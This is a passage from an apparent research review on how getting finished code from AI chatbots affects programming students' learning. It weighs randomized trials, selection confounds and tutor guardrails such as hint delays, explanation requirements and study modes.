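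Most chat logs lack the information needed to separate these cases. Detectors for older tutors rely on pauses, and the equivalent here would be the time between a student receiving a program and submitting it, along with any changes she made to it and any attempts before she asked. Kapoor and colleagues suggest studying submissions and chat messages together in this way.

A short pause would not prove gaming, because a student might paste in the corrected loop, see it pass, and only then work out why. Some pupils using the geometry tutor seem to have worked out the reasoning only after entering the answer from the last hint. How the student approaches the next exercise would be a better sign. If she gets a working loop for isRepeated and then tries the two-array version herself, she has probably not been gaming, even if her first attempt is wrong.

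## Do students who get code from AI learn less, and do struggling students lose most?

Chat logs record what students ask for but not what they learn, so several research teams have run randomized trials that test students without AI. Students with AI usually did better on the practice exercises. On the tests without AI, they did worse in some trials, about the same in others and better in a few. In the programming trials, the AI could explain code as well as write it, so none of them measured the effect of getting only code. It is even less clear whether struggling students lose most, because few trials included enough of them to tell.

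### Better exercise scores without a clear difference in knowledge

Patrick Bassner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed Iris, an AI tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions. In a 2026 trial in an introductory course, reported on Iris' web page *Study Results*, they compared it with ChatGPT and with no AI. Students had 90 minutes to write a program that adds up numbers using several threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. Each thread sums a share of the numbers, and the program combines the results. ChatGPT would write the whole program on request. Students without AI could use ordinary web resources.

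| | ChatGPT | Iris | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 88 | 91 | 96 |
| Average exercise score | 72% | 58% | 30% |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Motivation to do the work for its own sake | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The gap in exercise scores between students who used ChatGPT and those who used no AI was very large (d = 1.10). But all three groups improved on a knowledge test taken before and after the exercise, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.31). The groups also didn't differ significantly in how well they understood code (p = 0.14).

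Bassner and colleagues accordingly called their journal article "Less stress, better scores, same learning". Some summaries go further. Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) first reports no significant differences, but then states that the smooth progress students feel with unrestricted AI "only hides weaker engagement with core concepts and less learning". The trial did not find less learning; as far as the tests could measure, students learned as much with ChatGPT as with Iris. They preferred ChatGPT, rating it easier to use and more helpful with the exercise.

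However, the trial does not show that the groups learned the same amount. With about 90 students in each group, the plausible range for a difference between two groups extends roughly 0.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If ChatGPT lowered learning by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in four. The researchers also cut the sample from 452 to 275 because of poor-quality data, which can make the groups less comparable if the exclusions fall unevenly.

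The exercise scores of students without AI clustered at the low end, so many of them spent 90 minutes on a program that mostly did not work. They did not learn measurably more than students who could ask for the code. This fits John Anderson's view that an unsuccessful search for an answer teaches little, but 90 minutes may also be too short for any kind of help to make a measurable difference.

### Experienced developers learning a new library

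A second trial did find a loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had to write two programs with it, one of them a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chatbot that could see their code and would write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts.

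The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. That gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though it is often reported as "17% lower". The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, with a plausible range from about 0.2 to 1.3. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task.

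The groups differed most on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI had more practice at this, since they ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for people with AI. Some of these errors come from misunderstanding Trio. For instance, Python prints a warning if a programmer leaves out the word `await` before calling certain functions. Someone who pastes in correct code never sees the warning and has no reason to learn what it means. Similarly, a student who receives a finished isRepeated never has to work out why 4, 7, 9 counted as a repeat.

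This trial does not isolate the effect of code-only answers either, because just four of the 25 people with AI whose screens the researchers could review asked only for code. The other 21 asked for an explanation at least once.

### How scores varied with the way people used AI

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns. The table gives the average quiz score for each.

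| How people used the AI | People | Minutes on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and handed it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to check or repair their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
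| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These figures are descriptive. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, but people chose how to use it, and someone who asks about concepts may be a better programmer or more interested in Trio. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. So it would be a mistake to tell students that getting code first and asking about it afterwards leads to the highest scores.

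People who asked about concepts, or for code with an explanation, scored about the same as the group without AI, which scored 67%. Using AI in these ways may have done no harm here, but the table gives little reason to think it taught more than working without AI. The four people who handed in the AI's code are the closest match to students with code-only answers. They finished fastest but scored 28 points below the group without AI. Those who kept asking the AI for repairs did worst and took longest. People who typed out the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it in, which suggests that typing code out is not enough to learn from it.

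*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes a similar split in a series of trials run by another group with 1,222 participants. People with AI did better while they had it and worse once it was gone (d ≈ −0.42), and the loss was concentrated among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. The tasks were mathematics and reading comprehension, according to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026). These participants also chose what to ask for.

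Wu and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to testing answers without reasons, though it used logic puzzles instead of programs. In it, 124 adults used clues to put six objects in order. In the middle part of the session, 82 of them could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object, without any reasoning. Each press cost a small part of their bonus, and the price was higher for one group than for another. Nobody had help in the final part.

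In that final part, the three groups placed objects about equally accurately (p = 0.91). But the group that had had easy access to help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had help. Having answers available seems to have slowed people somewhat without measurably reducing their accuracy. Everyone also saw the full solution after each puzzle, which may have narrowed the differences. Many programming courses, by contrast, never show a model solution to students who pass.

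### Exams and course grades

The trials so far lasted an hour or two. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils who practised with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got practice grades 48% higher than pupils without it, but their grades on an exam without AI were 17% lower. This 17% is relative to the other pupils' grades, not in percentage points, so the loss is smaller than the "17%" in the Trio trial. A third group practised with a version that gave hints and did not lose marks on the exam. The experiment shows that unrestricted AI can lower exam marks in mathematics, but not that missing explanations were the cause, because the ordinary interface could explain its answers.

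The largest reported loss in a university comes from Maryland. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 15 of the instructors were randomly chosen to add the university's AI assistant to their course pages, in subjects ranging from English to biology. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant, and activity on the course website, such as submitting assignments and joining discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

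These losses are hard to attribute to tutoring. Bartanen, an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever used it, and that about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, it would have had to lower their grades by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 divided by 0.15) to produce the average loss. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which is not believable for a tool that many opened only once.

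The loss must therefore have come largely from something else. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could account for some of it. The offer of an assistant may also have changed how instructors taught or how students worked, even among those who never used it. An experiment in a free online programming course makes this second explanation a little more plausible. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues offered GPT-4 to 3,581 randomly chosen learners by email and with a button on the course page. Only 14% used it before an optional exam, yet 44.1% of those offered it took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the other 2,250 learners, a difference too large to be chance.

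The Maryland trial provides little evidence about code-only answers. The courses covered many subjects, and final grades include coursework as well as exams. Most instructors left the assistant in its default mode, which answers questions directly, and only two were using the mode that guides students towards an answer at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues report that about 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, but this category includes both finished answers and explanations.

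Other trials found gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a preregistered trial with 7,200 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students in 55 classes, found that AI improved learning when each instructor designed a tool for their own class instead of adding a standard one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the experiment in which undergraduates studied a new topic, access to AI raised unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly a quarter of what students without AI learned in the session. The researchers warn that students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test. The review of trials adds that the gains were concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their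 gains once they no longer had access, though again students had chosen how to use it.

### Do beginners lose more than stronger students?

Only one of the programming studies assigned both beginners and more experienced students to work with or without AI. In *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 beginners, who had taken only introductory courses, and 12 intermediate students. Everyone watched a ten-minute video about the sliding window, a technique for searching a list by moving two markers along it instead of checking every possible stretch. They then had 30 minutes to work on a problem that required it. Half of each group could use ChatGPT, and the others could use websites but no AI. Afterwards the students explained in writing how their program worked and how it used the technique, and two of the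 researchers rated the answers.

| | Beginners with ChatGPT | Beginners without | Intermediates with ChatGPT | Intermediates without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tests passed, out of 500 | 411 | 81 | 291 | 291 |
| Weak understanding of their own program | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Weak understanding of the technique | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Beginners gained far more from ChatGPT on the exercise than intermediates did, but did not clearly lose more understanding. At both levels, the ChatGPT group had three more students out of six who barely understood their own program than the comparison group. With groups this small, a difference of four against one could easily be chance. The gap between results and understanding stands out among beginners, since the group that passed the most tests also had the most students who could not explain their program.

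Six of the 12 students with ChatGPT, four beginners and two intermediates, pasted in the whole task and asked for a complete solution. Five of the six passed every test, but only one showed a strong understanding. That beginner asked for detailed explanations and read them carefully. Two other beginners also asked ChatGPT to explain the technique but still could not make sense of the program. Asking for an explanation is evidently not enough if the student cannot follow it, which is often the case for struggling students.

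In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather and colleagues studied 21 novices solving a programming problem with AI tools. Nearly all of them finished. The stronger students used AI to write code they already had in mind and ignored suggestions that did not fit. Those who struggled often followed unhelpful suggestions and afterwards overestimated how well they had done. They resembled the weaker solvers in the physics study by Chi and colleagues, who also seldom noticed what they had not understood. The study had no group without AI, so it could not show that AI made these students overrate themselves more than they otherwise would.

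A later study seems to point the other way. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, a 2026 conference paper, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues gave 19 students three programming problems, with ten minutes for each. Only during the second problem could students chat with LeetCoach, a tutor instructed to ask questions and never supply the main logic of a solution. Nine students answered fewer than half of a set of basic questions correctly, so the researchers classed them as novices.

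The study measured learning as the share of possible improvement a student achieved between the first and third problems. A student who goes from passing 40% of the tests to passing 70% gains 30 of the 60 points available, a score of 0.5. One who goes from 85% to 90% gains 5 of 15, a score of 0.33. On this measure the novices gained more than the advanced students and nearly caught up with them.

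This is weak evidence that AI tutors help novices most. The advanced students already passed more than 80% of the tests on the first problem, so they had little left to gain. The gains were not statistically significant, and without a group that had no tutor, the novices may have improved through practice alone. The platform also had a button that turned rough ideas into Python. The paper describes only the chat as limited to the second problem, so students may also have had some help with the code on the third. Above all, LeetCoach withheld finished code, so the results don't show what novices learn from receiving it.

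Larger trials do not give a consistent answer either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports that in the experiment on studying a new topic, the gains went mainly to students in the middle of the range, while scores at the top and bottom hardly changed. In the online course, offering GPT-4 lowered exam participation most among learners with moderate programming experience, from 51% to 44%. Among the least experienced, participation fell from 46% to 43%. Nie and colleagues wrote their tutor's instructions to keep students from getting direct solutions, which may have protected some beginners.

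In Maryland, by contrast, estimated grade losses were more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, as for other students. But many first-generation students do well, so being one is not a measure of struggling. Liu and colleagues also found generally limited evidence that the effects differed between groups. The doubts about the trial's average result apply to its results for smaller groups too.

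So the trials don't show that struggling students consistently lose more from AI than others.

### Why the students who ask most often do worst

Much of the evidence that AI harms weak students is correlational, which is particularly misleading here because weak students ask for more help. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Poitras and colleagues in which less proficient coders were more likely to use AI. In Kapoor's course, the lowest quarter of students were the most likely to request a solution to every exercise.

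A made-up example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose a class has 50 weak students, who would average 50 on the exam, and 50 strong students, who would average 80. Forty of the weak students and 10 of the strong ones regularly ask AI for finished code, and doing so has no effect on what anyone learns.

| | Weak students | Strong students | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for code | 40 | 10 | 56 |
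| Do not ask | 10 | 40 | 74 |

Students who ask for code score 18 points lower, although the code does them no harm. If the teacher compares weak students only with other weak students, the gap disappears. Researchers try to do the same by adjusting for earlier marks, but those marks measure ability imperfectly. A student may also fall behind during the term and start asking for code as a result. Any of these differences that the adjustment misses will look like an effect of AI.

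Selection can also make AI look good. In the online course with GPT-4, 62% of the learners who chose to use it took the exam, compared with 41% of those who were offered it but didn't use it. The learners who used it had also attended more of the weekly classes, so they were probably keener to begin with. When everyone who was randomly given the offer was compared with everyone who wasn't, the offer lowered the share taking the exam by about four percentage points. Barshay describes a similar case in Arizona, where pupils who solved at least two problems a week on a mathematics site with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a state-wide type of test than similar pupils who used it less, but the pupils who practised more may also have been more motivated.

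Selection effects in opposite directions can cancel out and leave no visible relationship. *Motivations for Using AI Tools in an Introductory Programming Class* (Varone, Fudge and colleagues, 2026) compared the midterm marks of 33 students with their use of a course chatbot. The correlation was 0.03 for the number of messages and 0.09 for the number of sessions. In preliminary results from sorting the messages by type, students who mostly asked for solutions had lower marks, and students who mostly asked for understanding had higher ones. This agrees with the patterns in the Trio trial but has the same weakness, because students who follow the lectures can more easily ask good questions.

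Studies that rely on students' own estimates of their AI use may be measuring something quite different. Varone and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much the students said they used AI and how much use the chatbot had recorded (a correlation of 0.09). One student claimed never to use AI despite several recorded sessions. Some of the mismatch may come from other chatbots, which the course did not record.

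Logs of practice work have similar limits. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and looked for signs of practice with AI, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick repairs. After ChatGPT appeared, ordinary users who showed more of these signs improved more slowly. Among users who were also on the rosters of elite contests that forbid AI, there was no significant link. Among recent entrants who had reached the finals of a university contest, a shift towards this kind of practice went with somewhat better results in that contest. Yao interprets this as a sign that those who qualified had used AI to support their practice, while many others had used it to replace practice, though he never observed anyone using AI. If he is right, the same record could come from students who are learning a great deal or from students who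 are learning nothing.

### How high scores hide who is struggling

Before AI, a teacher could often find struggling students by seeing who failed the exercises. In the sliding-window study, beginners with ChatGPT outscored intermediates without it but understood their own programs less well, so a teacher who saw only the test results would have offered help to the wrong group.

In Bassner and colleagues' study, a teacher could also have learned little from the ChatGPT scores about who understood threads, because those scores clustered near the top. Scores without AI clustered near the bottom, which would not have helped much either, since a student with one small misconception can fail as badly as a student who is lost. Scores with Iris were spread across the whole range. The researchers take this as a sign that students who understood the material did well with hints while others still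 had to work at it. The spread would be more useful to teachers if it matched what students knew, but the web page does not report whether it did.

The logic-puzzle experiment directly tested how well assisted work predicts unaided work. Wu and colleagues used people's speed and accuracy in the middle part of the session to predict how they would do without help in the final part. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had asked for answers, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. These errors are modest, since people placed about 3.4 to 3.9 objects a minute. But each request in that experiment revealed only one place out of six and cost money. A free chatbot that provides a whole program could make exercise marks a much worse guide to what students can do unaided.

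Marks can also mislead students about how much they have learned. Several people in the Trio trial wrote afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention, and one admitted to "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. But they had just taken a difficult quiz, while a student who passes isRepeated with pasted code gets no similar test until the exam.

Teachers can learn more from work that a chatbot did not produce. Yao reports that an MIT committee on AI in teaching suggested allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment forbids it. Forbidding AI in the main assessment makes the final mark more trustworthy, but if that exam is the first unaided test, it comes too late to help a student who has been lost since the second week. A five-minute exercise in class, such as writing a function that compares two arrays, would identify her while there is still time to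 teach her how loops work.

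## Do limits on handing over code help students learn?

Software designers limited help long before language models existed. Their limits usually led students to take fewer answers, but only sometimes helped them learn more.

### Delayed hints, a disapproving dog and a flashing button

By 2005 the Cognitive Tutors used in hundreds of American schools made pupils wait for the bottom-out hint, although apparently nobody had tested whether waiting helped. In *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, Murray and VanLehn (2005) ran a test with 60 students and a calculus tutor. They asked 27 students not to request help unless they really needed it, warned them of a "substantial delay", and made the software wait ten seconds before each hint. The other 33 got hints at once. In both groups the tutor volunteered help about half the time when a student chose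 a new step or made an error.

Students who faced the delay asked for help 7.4 times on average, and the others asked 22.8 times, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. Among the 28 students with the lowest pretest scores, those with the delay gained 4.9 points out of 28 and those without it gained 1.8. The delay may have helped these struggling students, but with 14 in each group, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.099).

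Across both groups, students who asked for fewer hints scored higher on the post-test, even after adjusting for the pretest. If the requests had caused the low scores, cutting them by two-thirds should have raised scores noticeably, but it didn't. Much of the correlation probably arises because students who are lost ask for more hints.

Marwan and colleagues later wrote that the delay had eliminated help abuse, which is an overstatement. Students still made requests, and a few found a new way to get hints by repeatedly selecting and cancelling a step until the tutor gave one automatically.

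Baker and colleagues' animated dog, which looked displeased when pupils gamed the system, reduced gaming. Learning improved mainly among pupils who received many of the extra exercises that came with it, and they learned considerably more than gamers usually do. Pupils had to game a lot to receive many exercises, so the number each pupil received was not random.

Marwan and colleagues tried to time hints better instead of just delaying them. They measured the average time earlier students had needed for each objective of an iSnap task, such as drawing a shape. When a new student took longer than that, a hint button started flashing beside the student's code, and another hint became available every two minutes while the student was stuck. Fifteen novices worked with this display, and 15 others could ask for hints whenever they liked.

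Two researchers who did not know which display each student had used judged that 73% of the first group (11 students) and 33% of the second (5 students) sought help productively. The published p-value is 0.14, and recalculating it from these counts gives about 0.07, so the difference is not statistically significant either way. No students with the new display abused hints, but they had little opportunity to, because the software offered no hints to students who were keeping pace.

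In the ordinary group, seven unproductive students had avoided hints and three had abused them. A rule that only restricts help would not have helped the students who avoided it. Students with the flashing button opened an average of 3.1 hints, compared with 1.8 for those without it. On a second task without hints, the group with the new display finished in an average of 8.9 minutes and the other group in 10.6, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

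### How AI tutors hold back code

An AI tutor needs a different kind of limit, because a language model can write the whole program in its first reply. The simplest guardrail is an instruction to guide and not to solve, which the software sends to the model with every student message. Some tutors have further guardrails. CodeAid, which Kazemitabaar and colleagues built in 2024, has students choose a type of help from a menu, then answers with pseudocode (an outline of a program in ordinary words) or marks the faulty lines in the student's own code. *Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes PeteChat, a tutor for Python courses at Purdue University that treats current homework differently from other questions.

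The table applies each guardrail to the faulty isRepeated function, whose inner loop starts at i instead of i + 1. The replies are invented.

| Guardrail | Used in | What the student might get | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to write code, plus a software check of each reply | CodeHelp | "The loop compares each element with itself." | Words can give away a short fix |
| Pseudocode | CodeAid | "For each element, compare it with every later element." | It contains the whole method |
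| Marking the faulty line | CodeAid | The inner loop highlighted, with a suggestion in words | Finding the line was most of the work |
| Recognising current homework | PeteChat | A first hint and a reminder of the course's rules | It covers only assignments that teachers have entered |

In PeteChat, teachers tag their assignments when they upload them, and the software compares each student question with the tagged assignments that are still open. If it finds a match, the tutor withholds the solution and gives step-by-step hints. If the student persists, the tutor offers to explain the concepts or suggests visiting a teacher's office hours. When a student pastes in an error message, the tutor explains the message and its probable cause, then asks what the student thinks is wrong before giving more help.

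Few researchers have counted how often code gets through such guardrails. Li and colleagues analysed 142 student messages sent to an earlier version of PeteChat that had no guardrails. Students asked outright for a solution in 7% of the messages and tested what the system would do in 13%, rising to 22% when they were debugging homework. The tutor sometimes supplied the solution. The researchers have not yet published the same counts for the version with guardrails, or any results on learning.

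An instruction alone clearly does not always stop a tutor from handing over code. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, a study by researchers at Delft University of Technology, used a tutor called Juno that was instructed to ask guiding questions and avoid direct solutions. In the first weeks, a common sequence in the logs was that a pupil hit an error, asked Juno, pasted in the code it supplied and saw the program run. Juno used Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. Newer models probably follow such instructions more closely, but a pupil can also keep asking. The biochemistry tutor that Kobler and colleagues studied gave answers when students pressed it.

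### What students keep when the hints stop

Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, tested help without corrected code in a first-semester course for 257 computing students. All the students saw the usual error messages when a C# program would not compile (meaning the computer could not translate it into something it could run). A randomly chosen half also got an explanation from GPT-4, but only for the first half of each weekly module.

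While they had the explanations, these students scored about 3 points out of 100 higher on their final submissions (p = 0.041). They were also less likely to submit seven or more times without ever solving the problem. In the second half of each module, without the explanations, the two groups no longer differed significantly on any measure. Students had not become noticeably better or worse at fixing errors.

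The guardrail blocked code, but GPT-4's explanations could still give away the answer. One included the instruction to "add a semicolon ; at the end of the line", which left the student nothing to work out. The help was also limited to programs that fail to compile. The faulty isRepeated compiles, so a student stuck on it would have received no explanation.

Zhou and colleagues compared restricted help with no AI, so their study cannot show whether the restriction itself did any good. Testing that requires comparing students who have a restricted tutor with students whose tutor gives answers. Bassner and colleagues compared their hint-giving tutor with ChatGPT and found no significant difference in learning. Bastani and colleagues did find a difference in their high-school mathematics experiment, where pupils with an ordinary ChatGPT interface lost marks on the exam and pupils with a hint-giving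 version did not.

That experiment took place at a large school in Turkey with nearly 1,000 pupils, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The pupils practised in four 90-minute sessions, and the control group had only textbooks and notes. Pupils who used the hint-giving version had practice grades 127% higher than the control group's, but their exam grades were about the same. The restriction therefore prevented a drop in exam grades but did not raise them. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that pupils may have disengaged once they realised the tutor would not give them answers.

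Besides the restriction, the two versions also differed in the information they had. Teachers had given the hint-giving version the correct solution to each problem and a set of common mistakes, while the ordinary version had to work the problems out and often got them wrong. Some of the harm from the ordinary version could have come from its wrong answers rather than from students being given answers.

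### Teaching pupils to ask for less

The Delft researchers tried to change what pupils asked for instead of tightening Juno's instructions. They worked with 18 pupils at a Dutch high school, most of them new to programming. Pupils whose messages in the first six weeks included a larger share of executive requests (requests for solutions) tended to get lower midterm marks, with a correlation of −0.85. The share of instrumental requests, which ask for understanding, was almost uncorrelated with marks (−0.05).

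The correlation of −0.85 is very strong, but among 19 pupils at a second school who used Juno without any guidance, it was only −0.26, which could easily be chance. Pupils with little programming experience also tended to send more messages. When the researchers adjusted for experience, the link between the number of messages and midterm marks was no longer significant.

After the midterm, the researchers discussed the two kinds of request with the first class, then met briefly with each pupil to look at that pupil's past messages. The share of executive requests fell significantly afterwards (p = 0.036, 14 pupils with data for both periods). Pupils also pasted in fixes less often after an error and more often consulted Juno when their program was already running.

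The average exam mark rose from 7.28 out of 10 on the midterm to 7.56 on the final, but the rise was not significant (p = 0.083). Even a significant rise would have meant little, because the two exams were different. At first, 58% of the requests from one pupil, whom the researchers call Sam, were executive. Later, 64% were instrumental, yet Sam's mark fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Another pupil, Mary, made a similar change, and her mark rose from 7.30 to 8.65. Sam may have known too little for good questions to help much before the exam.

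The researchers attribute the change in requests directly to their intervention. That is likely but not certain, because executive requests also fell, though erratically, at the second school, and the researchers did not randomly assign pupils to schools.

### Explaining the code before using it

A stricter approach lets the AI write code but stops students from using it until they can explain it. Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* with 78 people, mostly undergraduates, who knew basic JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, a toolkit for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a web page where students choose courses and get a warning if two overlap.

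One group worked without AI. Another could insert code from Anthropic's Claude with one click. A third used the same AI, but each time they tried to insert its code, they had to explain in a window why the code worked before they could continue. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5. To score a 3, the explanation had to describe cause and effect, such as saying that the page waits for the database to confirm a course before displaying it. Anyone who scored lower got two or three guiding questions and had to try again.

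Then everyone lost access to AI, and the experimenter put a bug in their programs. A course now appeared to be added but disappeared when the user refreshed the page, because the program no longer waited for the database. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | No AI | AI without limits | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the web page | 65% | 92% | 89% |
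| Average minutes spent building it | 88 | 48 | 65 |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

People who had to explain the code built nearly as good a page as those with unlimited AI, and were 38 percentage points more likely to repair the bug, with a plausible range from about 14 to 63. They also worked faster than people without AI. The gap in repairs is large for an unaided test, and larger than the effect of self-explanation prompts in iSnap, where people only had to type 20 characters and nothing checked what they wrote.

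Mayr summarises the rule as allowing AI only when students could explain their intentions. In fact they gave self-explanations of code the AI had already written. The experiment is therefore good evidence that finished code can teach beginners something if the software makes them work through it.

However, some of the advantage may be specific to this test. The blocking window always showed the question "How does it handle state updates?" (state is the data a program currently holds, such as the chosen courses). The planted bug was a faulty state update, so the group had in effect practised the exam question several times. A bug in another part of the page might have produced a smaller gap. Sankaranarayanan also concedes that the interruptions alone could have contributed, since they slowed people down. The people with unlimited AI could also ask for explanations, so they weren't limited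 to code-only answers. The six who repaired the bug had asked for explanations about four times per session, while the 20 who failed had hardly ever asked.

The rule also irritated people. At first, 72% of those who had to explain code called the window annoying or an obstacle, and they needed an average of 2.4 attempts to get past it. Most rejected explanations only repeated the request or the names in the code. Students with a deadline might be less patient than these participants, who were earning $15 an hour.

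### Requiring the next problem unaided

Another way to keep students from relying on answers is to make sure the answer to one problem won't let them pass the next. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a version of this in mathematics with more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee, aged roughly 11 to 14. In one 50-minute lesson, the pupils practised topics such as dividing fractions on a platform called NUMI. A randomly chosen half used an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers and, after a first mistake, led the pupil through the solution step by step. The other half saw a written worked solution after a mistake.

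Half of each group also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. This is a simple form of mastery learning, in which students stay on a topic until they show they have learned it. Extracting an answer from the tutor then doesn't help a pupil, because the next question has different numbers. The tutor's button for help starting a problem also disappeared after each use until the pupil had tried two more questions.

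The rule made pupils practise more, and the share who reached three correct answers in a row rose by 29 percentage points. A week later, though, they did no better on a test than pupils without the rule. Some had probably reached three in a row by guessing or by getting used to the format. The AI tutor without the rule made no clear difference either.

Of the pupils who had both the rule and the AI tutor, 40.2% correctly answered the test question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of pupils who had the rule and written solutions (p = 0.065). The 3.2-point difference is small, but the practice itself had raised scores by only about 4 points. The AI tutor seems to have worked mainly by helping pupils recover from mistakes. After an error, their next answer was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right, although they took nearly three minutes longer to get back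 to a correct answer. Because they worked more slowly, they reached fewer of the later and harder questions. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that the advantage did not extend to harder problems.

Programming teachers could copy the rule by asking for a second function after isRepeated, such as one that checks whether two arrays share a value. But a chatbot can write the second function as easily as the first. The rule worked in NUMI because pupils were in class and the tutor beside the exercise did not give answers.

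### Study modes in general chatbots

The large AI companies now offer guardrails as an option in their general chatbots. ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning, and Claude's learning mode all lead the student with questions and hints instead of answering directly. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* explains that study mode runs on instructions to the model, and that the company accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes" so that it could change the mode quickly. Study mode therefore has the same weakness as Juno, and a student can also switch it off mid-conversation.

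In October 2025, *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated study mode or Guided Learning in live classrooms. The companies behind them have since published trials of both. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports on more than 300 college students who studied for neuroscience and microeconomics exams in sessions of about 40 minutes. Some used one of two versions of study mode, and the others used Google Search and YouTube without AI. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher. In neuroscience, where technical problems cut into some students' study time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

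The trial of Guided Learning was longer, at eight weeks. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, where the researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons. Pupils' scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (p = 0.029), enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of those without Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that all 12 schools were in one district, Port Loko, so the gain could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

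Neither result shows that withholding answers helped students. OpenAI had no comparison group using ordinary ChatGPT, and Google measured the effect of whole lessons built around Gemini, with a teacher in the room. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* reports that pupils sought understanding rather than direct answers in more than 90% of conversations, but pupils in a supervised lesson have less reason to demand answers than students working alone with an assignment due.

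The available figures for Claude describe access. Glasp's *AI study modes compared*, a software company's blog post, lists partner universities including Northeastern, with about 50,000 students, but includes nothing on what they learned.

### Students who go elsewhere

The main drawback of a restricted tutor is that students can leave it for an unrestricted chatbot, usually in another browser tab. Most students who used the Austrian Python tutor had also used an unrestricted chatbot. Teaching assistants at Purdue told Li and colleagues that students often paste the assistants' advice into ChatGPT instead of thinking it through. At the second Dutch school, pupils used Juno less after the first weeks and went back to asking their teacher. None of these studies counted how many students left because of a restriction, and the Delft researchers did not monitor students' use of other chatbots.

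Most of the favourable results come from settings where students could not easily switch to another tool. Sankaranarayanan's participants shared their screens, and the Tennessee pupils worked in class. The same limits would probably help less with homework, where a student who tires of having to explain code before continuing can get it from a chatbot that doesn't require explanations.

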